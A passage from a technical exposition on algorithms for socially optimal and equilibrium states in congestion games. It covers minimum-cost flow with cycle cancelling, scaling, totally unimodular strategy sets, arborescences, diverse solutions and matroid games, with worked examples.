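The third unit goes backwards along u→v, which represents rerouting an earlier player. That player switches from s-u-v-t to s-u-t, and the new player takes s-v-t, replacing the earlier one between v and t. The load on u→v therefore falls by one. The fourth unit does the same to the other player on the middle arc. This leaves two players on each outer route, with the minimum total delay of 24.

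Without cancelling, the third player would have to choose between s-u-t and s-v-t, which each add 5 + 4 = 9 to the total, and s-u-v-t, which adds 10. Suppose the third player takes s-u-t. The fourth then takes s-v-t, which also adds 9, and the total comes to 2 + 6 + 9 + 9 = 26. The first two players' routes were good when the network was empty but became bad once others arrived.

Without cancelling, the total delay can be arbitrarily larger than the optimum. Suppose two players travel through the same network, where s→u and v→t each have a delay of 0 for one user and a large number M for two, and s→v and u→t each have a delay of 1. The first player takes s-u-v-t with a total delay of 0. Without cancelling, the second player has to share s→u or v→t with the first, which brings the total delay to at least 2M + 1. With cancelling, the second unit of flow uses s→v, cancels the first unit on u→v,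 and then uses u→t. This adds only 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 to the total delay and leaves one player on s-u-t and the other on s-v-t.

Cancelling negative cycles always leads to the optimum because a flow has minimum cost exactly when no cycle in its residual network has negative total cost. Végh (2011) uses this standard test in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for a Class of Minimum-Cost Flow Problems*. If there is a negative cycle, sending a unit around it reduces the cost. Conversely, suppose another flow has lower cost. The difference between the two flows balances at every node, so it splits into cycles of the residual network. The costs of these cycles add up to a negative number, so at least one cycle is negative.

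It remains to check that sending a unit along a minimum-cost path never creates a negative cycle. Label each node with the minimum cost of a residual path to it from s. If a residual edge from a to b has cost p, the label of b is at most the label of a plus p, with equality on the chosen path. Sending the unit adds only the reverses of the edges on this path. The reverse edge from b to a has cost −p, which equals the label of a minus the label of b, so it also satisfies the inequality. Summing the inequalities around any cycle cancels the labels, so the cycle's total cost is at least zero.

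After each unit is added, the flow is therefore optimal for the number of players routed so far. In the example, the smallest total delays for one, two, three and four players are 2, 8, 16 and 24. A planner who doesn't know how many drivers will turn up can compute the flow for the largest number expected and also get the optimum for every smaller number. The optimal states can differ a lot, though. In the example, everyone should use the middle arc when there are two players, but nobody should when there are four.

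### Cycles in the flow

A minimum-cost flow may include load on cycles as well as on the N routes from s to t. If a walk in step 4 revisits a node, we cut the cycle out of the walk and discard it. Any load left after we have extracted N routes also lies on cycles, and we discard it too.

Discarding loops does not increase the cost when delays are nonnegative, because removing one unit from an arc with load x reduces the cost by m(x) ≥ d(x) ≥ 0.

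When delays can be negative, a minimum-cost flow may include cycles that are not part of any player's route. Suppose that the network contains a ring of arcs, each with a delay of −1 at every load, and that no route from s to t touches it. The cheapest flow then sends as many units as possible around the ring, which lowers the total cost even though no player can use those arcs. For weakly convex delays, m(x) is at least m(1) = d(1), so removing a loop from the flow can't raise the cost if the single-user delays d(1) on each directed cycle of the network add up to zero or more. This condition always holds in networks without directed cycles, for instance when the nodes are successive points in time.

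Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. With a single player and a delay of −1 on every arc, the player's best route is the longest path from s to t that visits no node twice. An efficient algorithm for finding this path would also determine whether some route visits every node exactly once, which is NP-hard.

### One origin, many destinations

The players may have different destinations, as long as they all start at s. Meyers and Schulz prove their theorem in this form. Only the demands change. The origin supplies N units, and each destination demands one unit for each player going there. Splitting the flow gives the right number of routes to each destination, and since every route starts at s, a player can take any route that ends at their destination.

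Suppose that in the four-player network two players want to go to t and the other two only to v. The cheapest flow puts two units on each of s→u, s→v, u→v and v→t, and none on u→t. Its cost is 4 + 8 + 0 + 4 = 16. All four players reach v, two through u with a delay of 2 and two directly with a delay of 4. The two who continue to t each have a further delay of 2.

The flow doesn't determine which players take which route. If the players bound for t go through u, each of the four players has a delay of 4. If the players bound for v go through u, they have a delay of 2 each and the others have 6 each. The total delay is 16 either way, so the planner can choose the fairer assignment.

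Problems outside traffic can also take this form. Suppose each job can run only on some machines. Let an arc with the machine's delay run from s to each machine, and an arc with zero delay run from each machine to every job it can run. Each job is then the destination of one player. *Separable convex optimization over indegree polytopes* (2025) uses the same parallel copies to choose a direction for every edge of a graph when the cost at each node is a convex function of the number of edges pointing to it. In congestion game terms, each edge is a player who picks one of its two end nodes. The costs of a node's copies are the successive increases in the node's cost, just as m(i) is the increase in load times delay.

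Reversing all arcs extends the method to players who start in different places but share a destination, such as commuters heading for the same city centre. The method fails when both origins and destinations differ, because the flow can connect one player's origin to another player's destination.

### The same network with other prices gives an equilibrium

Fabrikant and colleagues used the construction in 2004 to find an equilibrium instead of a social optimum. They gave the i-th copy the cost d(i) instead of m(i). The costs of the first x copies add up to d(1) + … + d(x), so a minimum-cost flow minimises Rosenthal's potential for the original game, and the resulting state is an equilibrium. This was the first proof that one can find an equilibrium in polynomial time in every symmetric network game with nondecreasing delays.

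In the four-player network, the copies of s→u and v→t now have prices 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three units all take s-u-v-t, at prices of 2, 4 and 6. The fourth unit can take any of the three ordinary routes, or the one that goes backwards along u→v, at a price of 8. The potential is 20 in each case, but the total delay is 32 if the fourth unit takes the middle route, 29 if it takes an outer route, and 26 if it goes backwards along u→v and cancels a unit there. All of these states are equilibria, so the way an implementation breaks ties can affect the players' total delay.

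The copies fill in order here because d is nondecreasing, so weak convexity is not needed. Even with the step delay 0, 1, 1, 1, a minimum-cost flow gives an equilibrium, although assigning the copies costs m(i) may not give the optimum. Meyers and Schulz suggest using the equilibrium as an approximate solution in such cases. Fabrikant and colleagues also apply the construction to infinitely divisible traffic, where it leads to a strongly polynomial algorithm for approximate equilibria if the delay functions are smooth enough.

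### Running time when the input lists every delay

Let the network have V nodes and E arcs. The construction creates N·E copies, which is no more than the number of entries in the input's table of delays.

An algorithm doesn't need to store the copies separately. At any moment each arc allows at most two moves, forwards on its next free copy and backwards on the last one in use, so each search for a minimum-cost route considers at most 2E moves. The node labels from the optimality proof can make all costs nonnegative, and then Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest routes, finds the next route in about E + V log V steps. The N searches take about N·(E + V log V) steps in total. Since a connected network has at least V − 1 arcs, this exceeds the size of the input by at most a logarithmic factor.

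The number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the delays have, so the method is strongly polynomial. No algorithm that reads the whole table can be much faster, because reading it takes N·E steps.

### Running time when the delays are formulas

The construction takes time exponential in the input length if each delay is a formula, such as αi⁴ + β, and the input gives the number of players in binary. One million has only 20 binary digits, but the construction would make a million copies of each arc. Even writing down a route for each player takes too long, so the output has to list routes with the number of players on each. At most E different routes are enough, because assigning to each route as many players as its least-loaded arc allows empties that arc, and no later route uses it.

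A remedy is to move players in large blocks first and in smaller blocks later. Végh describes the method of Minoux (1986), who adapted a scaling algorithm by Edmonds and Karp from fixed prices to convex costs. For blocks of Δ players, the price per player on an arc with load x is

[(x + Δ)·d(x + Δ) − x·d(x)] / Δ.

The algorithm sends blocks of size Δ along minimum-cost paths in the residual network, with cancelling as before. When it can't place any more blocks, it halves Δ. The new arc costs may create negative cycles, but changing the load on each arc by at most one block of the new size removes them. The algorithm then sends further blocks to repair the imbalances at the nodes. For Δ = 1 the arc cost is exactly m(x + 1), so if the block sizes are powers of two and the algorithm stops after the phase with Δ = 1, the resulting flow is an optimal integer flow.

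In the four-player network, we start with blocks of two. A block on s→u or v→t adds 2 per player to the total delay if the arc is empty, and 6 per player if it already carries one block. The first block takes s-u-v-t, which adds 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 per player. The second goes from s to v, back along u→v to u, and on to t, which adds 4 − 0 + 4 = 8 per player. The total is 2·4 + 2·8 = 24, and the final phase with single players does not lower it.

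This saves two searches with four players and far more with many. Each phase sends at most 2V + E blocks, which is 202 on the row of 51 junctions and 100 arcs. A million drivers require 20 phases, so the algorithm needs at most about 4,000 searches instead of a million.

*Convex separable optimization is not much harder than linear optimization* (Hochbaum and Shanthikumar, 1990) combines scaling with a result on how close fractional and whole-number solutions are. The method also applies to problems outside networks, provided that the square submatrices of the constraint matrix have small determinants. *Extending Tardos's Theorem to Separable Convex Quadratic Programming* (Cui, Li and Miao, 2026) gives a short proof of the closeness result. In a network, the difference between a fractional optimum and the nearest whole-number optimum splits into at most E cycles, each carrying some flow.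 If a cycle carried one unit or more, we could shift a whole unit around it from one solution towards the other. By convexity, both solutions would remain optimal, but they would be closer together, which contradicts the choice of the nearest one. So every cycle carries less than one unit, and the two loads on any arc differ by less than E.

Once we have a fractional optimum, we therefore need only about 2E copies of each arc, those around its fractional load. A network with 100 arcs needs about 200 copies per arc, regardless of the number of players.

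Whether an algorithm for delays given by formulas can be strongly polynomial depends on the formula. Végh found a strongly polynomial algorithm for affine delays a·i + b, where load times delay is quadratic, if the flow may be fractional. It takes on the order of E⁴ log E steps. In October 2026, Cui and colleagues extended the result from networks to all systems of linear equations with small whole-number coefficients. They credit the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol with constructing one subroutine.

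For polynomial delays of degree two or higher, Végh cites a proof by Hochbaum that no strongly polynomial algorithm exists, even for approximate solutions on a set of parallel arcs. The proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP. It rests on the fact that such an algorithm would have to find approximate roots of polynomials by elementary arithmetic, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients. The result covers the standard road-traffic formula, which includes a fourth power. It doesn't contradict the strongly polynomial method for tables, because an algorithm that is given a table with N entries per arc is allowed at least N steps.

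### Faster algorithms since 2022

Minimum-cost flow has become much faster to solve, at least in theory. For decades the best bound for general networks was roughly V·E steps, which Goldberg and Tarjan reached in 1987. Chen and colleagues reduced it to E^(1+o(1)) · log U · log C, where U and C bound the capacities and costs. The exponent 1 + o(1) approaches 1 as the network grows. Their algorithm improves a flow by repeatedly adding flow around a cycle with a good ratio of gain to length. It uses slightly more than E cycles, and a data structure finds each one very quickly by reusing the work done for earlier cycles.

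The same paper also gives an almost-linear-time algorithm that handles convex costs directly. It finds a flow whose cost is extremely close to the minimum, but the flow may be fractional, so a planner can't rely on it to route each player. The algorithm for fixed prices is exact, and its problem has a whole-number optimum. It suits congestion games better because one can apply it to the copies around a fractional optimum.

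The original algorithm uses random choices, which *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) avoids. In *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles*, Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) simplify the method by reading the cycles directly from a data structure for distances. Their algorithm also updates its answer as arcs are added one by one. Its running time is E multiplied by e^(O((log E)^(20/21) · log log E)). This factor eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of E, but if the hidden constant is 1, it exceeds a trillion for a million arcs, so the bound matters for the theory but gives little guidance on which program to run.

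Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak (2026), in *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs*, returned to the older approach of improving a flow through its residual network, as in the four-player run. Their randomised algorithm takes V^(2+o(1)) steps, the first improvement on Goldberg and Tarjan's bound by this approach. This running time is close to the best possible when most pairs of nodes have an arc between them. Road networks have far fewer arcs and are nearly planar, meaning that they can be drawn with few crossings. For planar networks, *Multiplicative Weights for Mixed Block Constraints and Maximum Multicommodity Flow* (2026) cites an exact algorithm that runs in linear time up to logarithmic factors. No such algorithm is known for general networks.

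## Strategy sets with totally unimodular constraints: aggregate, then decompose

The flow method first finds the best loads and then splits them into one route per player. Del Pia and colleagues proved that the same two phases work in every symmetric game whose strategies are the solutions of linear constraints with a totally unimodular matrix. These strategies need not be routes and can instead be work schedules or solutions to several classical graph problems.

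### Strategies as solutions of constraints

Suppose three workers have to cover four periods. Each must work in at least one of every two consecutive periods, and when i workers share a period, each of them has a delay of i. The periods are the resources. A strategy is a schedule (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) with a 1 for each period worked and a 0 for each period off, and the allowed schedules are the solutions in zeros and ones of

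x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1.

Eight of the sixteen conceivable schedules satisfy all three constraints, so the game has 8³ = 512 states.

In general, a strategy in a game with n resources is a list x of n zeros and ones that satisfies Ax ≥ b. The matrix A has a row for each constraint and a column for each resource, and the entries of b are integers. Upper limits and equations also fit this form, because multiplying by −1 turns "at most" into "at least" and an equation is a pair of inequalities. The game is symmetric if all players have the same A and b. For the workers, the rows of A are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

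A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Even a small matrix has many square submatrices, but a simple test is enough for most of the examples here.

**Claim.** A matrix with entries 0, 1 and −1 is totally unimodular if each column contains at most one 1 and at most one −1.

**Proof.** Take any square submatrix. If one of its columns is all zeros, the determinant is 0. If a column has a single nonzero entry, expanding along that column leaves, up to sign, the determinant of a smaller submatrix, and we repeat the argument. Otherwise every column contains one 1 and one −1. The rows then add up to zero, so the determinant is 0. ∎

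The balance conditions of a network have this form because each arc leaves one node and enters another. In a bipartite graph, the nodes fall into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. The graph's matrix has a row for each node and a column for each edge, with two 1s in each column. Multiplying the rows of one group by −1 produces the form in the claim and changes only the signs of determinants.

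Schedules like the workers' need one more step. Their matrices have the consecutive-ones property: the 1s in each row are adjacent, and this remains true in every submatrix. Subtracting from each column the column before it, starting from the right, leaves the determinant unchanged. A row whose 1s ran from column p to column q now has a 1 in column p, a −1 in column q + 1 if that column exists, and 0s elsewhere. The proof then works with rows and columns exchanged. For matrices without an obvious structure, Del Pia and colleagues point to an algorithm by Seymour that recognises total unimodularity in polynomial time.

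Determinants matter here because they can show that a linear programme has a whole-number optimal solution. A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints and allows fractional values. If the variables have upper and lower bounds, the points that satisfy the constraints form a polytope, a many-dimensional body with flat sides, and the function reaches its minimum at some vertex (corner). With n variables, each vertex is the only solution of some n of the constraints taken as equations, so by Cramer's rule each of its coordinates is a quotient of two determinants. If the constraint matrix is totally unimodular and the right-hand sides are whole numbers, the denominator is 1 or −1 and the numerator is a whole number. Every vertex then has whole-number coordinates, so an algorithm that returns an optimal vertex returns a whole-number solution.

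### Finding the best loads

**Theorem.** In a symmetric game with totally unimodular constraints and weakly convex delays, an algorithm can find a socially optimal state in strongly polynomial time.

The proof starts by adding up the players' constraints. Each of the N strategies satisfies Ax ≥ b, so the load vector z, which is their sum, satisfies Az ≥ Nb, and no load is below 0 or above N. For the three workers, the summed constraints are

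z₁ + z₂ ≥ 3, z₂ + z₃ ≥ 3, z₃ + z₄ ≥ 3.

We now look for whole-number loads that satisfy the summed constraints and minimize the sum of load times delay. Every state's loads satisfy these constraints, so this minimum is at most the least total delay. It could be lower if some loads satisfied the constraints without coming from any state, but the splitting phase will rule this out.

Load times delay is not a linear function of the load. The linear programme therefore has a variable yᵣ,ᵢ for each resource r and each i from 1 to N, equal to 1 if at least i players use r and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient in the objective is the marginal total delay mᵣ(i). The load on r is the sum of yᵣ,ᵢ over i, and by the telescoping identity the coefficients of the variables equal to 1 add up to load times delay. Because mᵣ(i) never decreases as i increases, some optimal solution sets each resource's variables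 to 1 in order of i, just as a minimum-cost flow can use the copies of an arc in order.

The matrix of the summed constraints consists of N copies of A side by side, because each resource r has one column for every yᵣ,ᵢ. This matrix is still totally unimodular. A square submatrix with a repeated column has determinant 0, and any other square submatrix is a submatrix of A, up to the order of its columns. The bounds 0 ≤ yᵣ,ᵢ ≤ 1 preserve total unimodularity because they add rows with a single nonzero entry, ±1, and expanding along such a row reduces the determinant to that of a smaller submatrix, up to sign. The linear programme therefore has an optimal solution in zeros and ones.

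For the workers, the objective coefficients are 1, 3 and 5 in each period, and the programme has 12 variables. Its minimum is 10, which the loads (1, 2, 2, 1) reach. No loads give a smaller value, because the loads in periods 1 and 2 add up to at least 3, as do those in periods 3 and 4. Two whole numbers that add up to at least 3 have squares that add up to at least 1 + 4 = 5, so the total is at least 10.

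The prices also remove the advantage of fractional loads. If we minimised the sum of squares over fractional loads, a load of 1.5 in each of the four periods would give 4 · 2.25 = 9, which is lower than any assignment of workers can achieve. In the linear programme, a load of 1.5 costs 1 for the first worker plus half of 3 for the second, so the total over four periods is 4 · 2.5 = 10.

### Splitting the loads, one strategy at a time

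The remaining step is to find N strategies that add up to the optimal loads z. Baum and Trotter showed in 1978 how to find them one at a time. Each choice must leave loads that the remaining players' strategies can add up to. In the example, the schedule (0, 1, 1, 1) is allowed and fits within the loads (1, 2, 2, 1), but it leaves (1, 1, 1, 0) for the other two workers. Each of them must work in at least one of periods 3 and 4, and the remaining loads include only one working period there.

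To avoid such dead ends, we choose a strategy s for which the remaining loads z − s satisfy the summed constraints for N − 1 players. This gives the conditions

b ≤ As ≤ Az − (N−1)b,

together with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 and z − (N−1) ≤ s ≤ z for every resource. The conditions on single resources are easy to read: a resource with load N must be in s, and a resource with load 0 must not.

**Claim.** Some list of zeros and ones satisfies all these conditions.

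**Proof.** The fractional vector z/N satisfies them. Since Az ≥ Nb, dividing by N gives A(z/N) ≥ b. The upper limit on As holds because Az − A(z/N) equals (N−1)/N times Az, which is at least (N−1)b. The limits on single resources hold because every load is between 0 and N. So the conditions describe a polytope that is not empty. Its matrix consists of the rows of A, their negatives and rows with a single nonzero entry, so it is totally unimodular, and all the right-hand sides are whole numbers. Every vertex of the polytope is therefore a list of zeros and ones. ∎

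We find a vertex by linear programming, assign it to a player, subtract it from the loads, and repeat with the remaining players. The table shows this for the workers.

| Workers left | Loads left | Conditions on the next schedule | Schedule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 2, 2, 1) | s₁ + s₂ = 1, 1 ≤ s₂ + s₃ ≤ 2, s₃ + s₄ = 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₃ + s₄ = 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
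| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | the schedule equals the remaining loads | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

In the first row, the loads of the three pairs of periods add up to 3, 4 and 3, and the other two workers together need 2 from each pair. This leaves at most 1, 2 and 1 for the first worker, which excludes the schedule (0, 1, 1, 1). The three workers' delays are 2 + 2 = 4, 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 10.

The loads (1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1) also have a total delay of 10. Each splits only into copies of the schedules (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives the workers delays of 2, 4 and 4. A planner who cares about fairness would prefer the loads (1, 2, 2, 1), but the algorithm minimizes only total delay and doesn't distinguish between them.

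The algorithm solves one linear programme with N·n variables and then fewer than N programmes with n variables each. For linear programmes with matrix entries 0, 1 and −1, the number of arithmetic operations in Tardos's 1986 algorithm depends on the size of the matrix but not on the size of the costs or right-hand sides. The whole method is therefore strongly polynomial, which completes the proof of the theorem. With prices d(i) instead of m(i), the same steps produce an equilibrium, as they do in networks.

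Kaibel, Onn and Sarrabezolles had used the same two phases in *The Unimodular Intersection Problem* (2015), where the players are only a modelling device. A shipper prepares N routes for a sensitive shipment and picks one at random at the last moment. An adversary who knows the prepared routes, but not the final choice, will attack an arc that all of them share. The shipper therefore wants to minimize the number of arcs shared by all N routes, then the number shared by at least N − 1, and so on.

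If there are E arcs, the i-th route on an arc should cost (E+1)^(i−1). An additional arc shared by all N routes then costs more than any possible saving on arcs with fewer routes. These prices increase with i, so their running averages form a weakly convex delay, and the shipper's best plan is a socially optimal state. Kaibel and colleagues solve this problem for every totally unimodular system of equations, which includes choosing N perfect matchings in a bipartite graph so that they overlap as little as possible.

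### Matchings, covers and stable sets

Del Pia and colleagues apply the theorem to four families of games on a bipartite graph, in addition to network games.

| Game | Resources | Strategy | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | edges | edges that share no node | at most one chosen edge at each node |
| Edge cover | edges | edges that together reach every node | at least one chosen edge at each node |
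| Vertex cover | nodes | nodes that together touch every edge | at least one chosen end on each edge |
| Stable set | nodes | nodes with no edge between them | at most one chosen end on each edge |

The workers play a vertex cover game on a path. The nodes are their four periods, and an edge joins each pair of consecutive periods.

For matchings, both phases work directly on the graph. The first phase replaces each edge by N parallel copies with weights m(1), …, m(N) and chooses a minimum-weight set of copies with at most N at each node. The second phase finds a matching among the chosen copies that covers every node with exactly N chosen copies. Removing this matching leaves at most N − 1 copies at each node, as required for the remaining N − 1 players.

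When delays are positive, the best matching is the empty one, so a matching game is interesting only if the players earn profits or must choose as many edges as possible. Del Pia and colleagues enforce the second requirement by changing the delays, although a constraint on the number of edges would also work. They subtract 2NnΔ + 1 from every delay, where Δ is the largest absolute value of any delay. The original total delays of two states differ by at most 2NnΔ, so one additional use of a resource now outweighs any such difference. Every player in an optimal state therefore has a largest possible matching. The delays remain weakly convex, so the theorem still applies. Adding the constant instead makes the players choose the smallest possible covers.

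One application is advertising on a bipartite road network, where every road joins an entry node to an exit node. An advertiser who wants to reach every traveller at the least cost places an advertisement on each node of a smallest vertex cover. The more advertisers use a node, the less likely a traveller is to notice any one of them, and this lost attention is the delay in the model.

The bipartite assumption excludes odd cycles, because even one can make the method fail. Suppose five periods repeat daily, so period 5 is followed by period 1, and two workers must each work in at least one of every two consecutive periods. Placing one worker in each period satisfies the summed constraints, because every pair of consecutive periods has a load of 2, and gives a total delay of 5. But each period belongs to only two of the five pairs, so each worker needs at least three periods, and the two workers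 need at least six in total. The least total delay is therefore 8, with loads such as (2, 1, 1, 1, 1). The constraint matrix for this cycle has determinant 2 or −2, depending on the order of its rows.

The method can be made to work for this schedule by adding the constraint that each worker works at least three periods and fixing the total number T of periods worked by all N workers. The constraint z₅ + z₁ ≥ N is then equivalent to z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≤ T − N, so every constraint concerns a run of consecutive periods. We solve one linear programme for each T from 3N to 5N and keep the best loads. For the splitting phase, Kaibel and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Gijswijt, which extends the decomposition to "nearly" totally unimodular matrices. In such a matrix, subtracting suitable multiples of one fixed row from the others leaves a totally unimodular matrix.

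Such a repair is unlikely for matchings in arbitrary graphs. *Approximate Shifted Combinatorial Optimization* (Koutecký, Levin and colleagues, 2017) shows that finding the optimum in this case is NP-hard, even for two players and graphs with three edges at every node.

### Kleer and Schäfer's two conditions

The proof uses total unimodularity twice, first to make the optimal loads whole numbers and then to split them into strategies. Kleer and Schäfer replace total unimodularity with two conditions, one for each use. In their games, all players have the same constraint matrix A, but each player i may have a different right-hand side bᵢ. The solutions of the summed constraints form the aggregation polytope.

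The integer decomposition property holds if every integer vector in the aggregation polytope can be split into a sum of valid strategies, one per player. The integer points of the polytope are then exactly the possible load vectors.

The condition for whole-number loads is box-total dual integrality. Every linear programme has a dual programme, which assigns a price to each constraint and has the same optimal value. A system of constraints is totally dual integral if, whenever the costs are whole numbers and the optimum is finite, the dual has an optimal solution in which every price is a whole number. It is box-totally dual integral if this remains true after we add any rational lower and upper limits on the variables.

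The algorithm needs only one consequence of this definition. If the right-hand sides of the constraints are whole numbers, then adding any whole-number limits on the loads to the aggregation polytope gives a polytope whose vertices have whole-number coordinates. Suppose the linear programme has an optimal solution with fractional loads. Rounding each load down and up gives its limits. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, the cost of a resource rises at the constant rate m(i), so the total cost is linear within these limits. Some whole-number vertex of the restricted polytope therefore has a total cost no higher than that of the fractional solution.

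The workers' loads are 1.5, so the limits are 1 and 2 in every period. The cut polytope contains all three optimal load vectors, and each has the same cost as the fractional solution.

For symmetric games there is an equivalent description in terms of loads. Let P be the polytope whose vertices are the strategies, and let NP be P scaled by a positive integer N. *Recent Progress on Integrally Convex Functions* (2022) states that P is box-totally dual integral exactly when every NP has integer vertices after any integer bounds are placed on its coordinates. NP is the aggregation polytope for N players, so the condition requires integer vertices for every number of players. Checking P alone is not enough, because a polytope with 0-1 vertices always passes for N = 1 but may fail for N = 2.

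A totally unimodular matrix satisfies both conditions in a symmetric game. *Totally equimodular matrices* (2025) studies a larger class that arises from the box condition. In these matrices, the nonzero full-size determinants of any set of independent rows all have the same absolute value, which need not be 1. The matrix of the five-period cycle belongs to this class because its five rows have a determinant of absolute value 2, and fewer rows give only 0, 1 and −1. Such a matrix does not guarantee integer decomposition, as the load of one worker in every period shows.

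### Two players with different endpoints

Networks in which the players have different origins and destinations show what goes wrong without integer decomposition. Player 1 travels from s₁ to t₁ and player 2 from s₂ to t₂. There are four arcs:

- s₁→t₁ and s₂→t₂ each have a constant delay of 1;
- s₁→t₂ and s₂→t₁ have no delay.

Each player's only route is an arc with delay 1, so the total delay is 2. The summed constraints require one unit to leave each origin and one unit to reach each destination. Sending one unit along s₁→t₂ and one along s₂→t₁ satisfies these constraints with a total delay of 0, but each player ends up at the other player's destination.

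The matrix is still that of a network, so it is totally unimodular and the optimal loads are integers, but these loads may not split into a valid path for each player. Each player's constraints specify an origin and a destination, and adding the constraints up loses this information. Networks with a common origin avoid this problem and satisfy both of Kleer and Schäfer's conditions, even if the players' destinations differ. So do matroid games in which players have different strategy sets. When both origins and destinations differ, finding the optimum is NP-hard, so a better choice of constraints is unlikely to help.

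### Arborescences

Suppose N broadcasts start from the same server r, and each must reach every computer in a network of one-way links. The links for one broadcast form an arborescence, a tree with exactly one route from r to every other computer. Links slow down as more broadcasts use them.

Suppose a server r and two computers a and b are connected by the links r→a, r→b, a→b and b→a, each with delay i when i broadcasts use it. For two broadcasts, a and b must each receive two units of load. Loads of 2 on both a→b and b→a meet these requirements, but then nothing leaves the server, so we also require the links entering {a, b} from outside to carry at least two units in total. With one broadcast on each link, all the constraints hold and the total delay is 4, the minimum. These loads split into the trees r→a→b and r→b→a.

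Edmonds proved that these constraints are sufficient in general. If every node except r receives exactly N units, and at least N units enter every nonempty set of nodes not containing r, then the loads split into N arborescences. The integer decomposition property therefore holds, and Kleer and Schäfer show that the box condition does too.

With V nodes there are 2^(V−1) − 1 such sets, too many to list as constraints. The algorithm instead uses a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a vector and either confirms that it satisfies every constraint or returns one that it violates. For arborescences, the oracle computes a maximum flow from r to each node. If fewer than N units can reach some node, the minimum cut gives a violated constraint. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programming, needs only such an oracle. Kleer and Schäfer use it to find optimal loads in time polynomial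 in the number of players, the number of resources and the length of a single constraint, regardless of the number of constraints.

The choice of trees still matters. In the example, r→a and r→b also form an arborescence that fits within the loads, but removing it leaves a→b and b→a, a cycle that the server cannot reach. Efficient algorithms can split loads into arborescences, but they rely on the structure of these trees.

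Kleer and Schäfer know of no efficient splitting algorithm that works for every polytope with the integer decomposition property, even when all players have the same strategies. The property guarantees that a split exists but gives no method for finding one, so efficient algorithms have to be found case by case. They identify a stronger property under which Baum and Trotter's peeling works. For every whole-number load vector z, the points s of P for which z − s lies in P enlarged by a factor of N − 1 must form a polytope with whole-number vertices. The proof above showed that polytopes with totally unimodular constraints have this property. Kleer and Schäfer also leave open whether integer decomposition implies the box condition for polytopes whose vertices have only 0 and 1 as coordinates. If it does, the box condition need not be assumed separately.

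### Pairs of resources and diverse solutions

Some games outside this framework can still be solved. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) limits the size of the strategies instead of their structure. It gives an efficient algorithm for symmetric games in which each strategy contains at most two resources, whichever pairs are allowed.

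Suppose three players share six resources, split into two groups of three, and each player picks two resources from the same group. Each resource has a delay of i when i players use it. A load of 1 on every resource would have a total delay of 6. This load vector is half the sum of all six strategies, so it lies in the enlargement of P by 3 and satisfies every linear constraint that the sums of three strategies satisfy. But no state produces it, because each player adds 2 to the total load of one group, and a total of 3 in each group is odd. Integer decomposition therefore fails here, and additional linear constraints cannot restore it.

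The method of Bilò and colleagues finds the loads and the strategies together. They state it for the potential, and with the prices m(i) it minimises the total delay:

1. Make N nodes for each resource, with prices m(1), …, m(N).
2. For each allowed pair of resources, join every node of one resource to every node of the other. The cost of an edge is the sum of its two nodes' prices.
3. Find the cheapest set of N edges that share no node, and give each player the pair of resources that one edge joins.

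If a strategy has only one resource, a dummy resource with no delay completes the pair. The graph need not be bipartite, but a minimum-weight matching of a given size can be found in polynomial time in any graph. The running time grows as N³n³. In the example, the method puts two players in one group and one in the other, with loads of 2, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 and a total delay of 8. The approach is limited to pairs, since Bilò and colleagues prove that minimising the potential is NP-hard for strategies with three resources, even with linear delays.

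A planner may want several good solutions that differ from one another, in case the favourite turns out to be impractical. Iwamasa, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for finding diverse solutions via network flow*, find such solutions by computing the optimum of a congestion game. They measure the diversity of N solutions by counting, for every pair, the elements that belong to exactly one of the two. An element contained in x solutions contributes x(N − x) = Nx − x² to this count. When all solutions have the same size, the terms Nx add up to a constant, so maximising diversity is the same as minimising the sum of x². This sum is the total delay of a game in which each player chooses one solution and every element has delay i when i players use it.

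They also consider a second measure, the number of elements that appear in at least one solution. This corresponds to the delay 1 − 1/i, which only just qualifies as weakly convex. An element with load x ≥ 1 adds x − 1 to the total delay, one for each solution after the first that contains it.

Iwamasa and colleagues apply this to minimum cuts, the smallest sets of arcs whose removal separates s from t. Their algorithm labels each node with the number of cuts that leave it on t's side, using minimum-cost flow to find the best labels. Splitting is then trivial because the i-th cut separates the nodes labeled i or higher from the rest. In a network with V nodes and E arcs, the running time is about V + (N·E)^(1+o(1)), compared with N⁵V⁵ for the earlier method.

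## Matroid games: players with different strategy sets

If players have different strategy sets, the best loads may not split into valid strategies. In the network with two origins and two destinations, for example, each player ended up at the other's destination. This cannot happen in a matroid game, even if no two players have the same strategy set. Matroid games include those in which players build spanning trees and those in which each player picks one machine from a personal list.

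### Two examples of a matroid

A matroid consists of a finite set of resources and a nonempty collection of subsets, the independent sets, which obey two rules:

- Every subset of an independent set is independent.
- If I and J are independent and J is smaller, some resource in I but not in J can join J and leave it independent.

A basis of a matroid is an independent set that is not contained in a larger independent set. All bases have the same size, called the rank of the matroid, because the exchange rule would otherwise let us add an element of a larger basis to a smaller one. In a matroid game, each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, and each player can have a different matroid.

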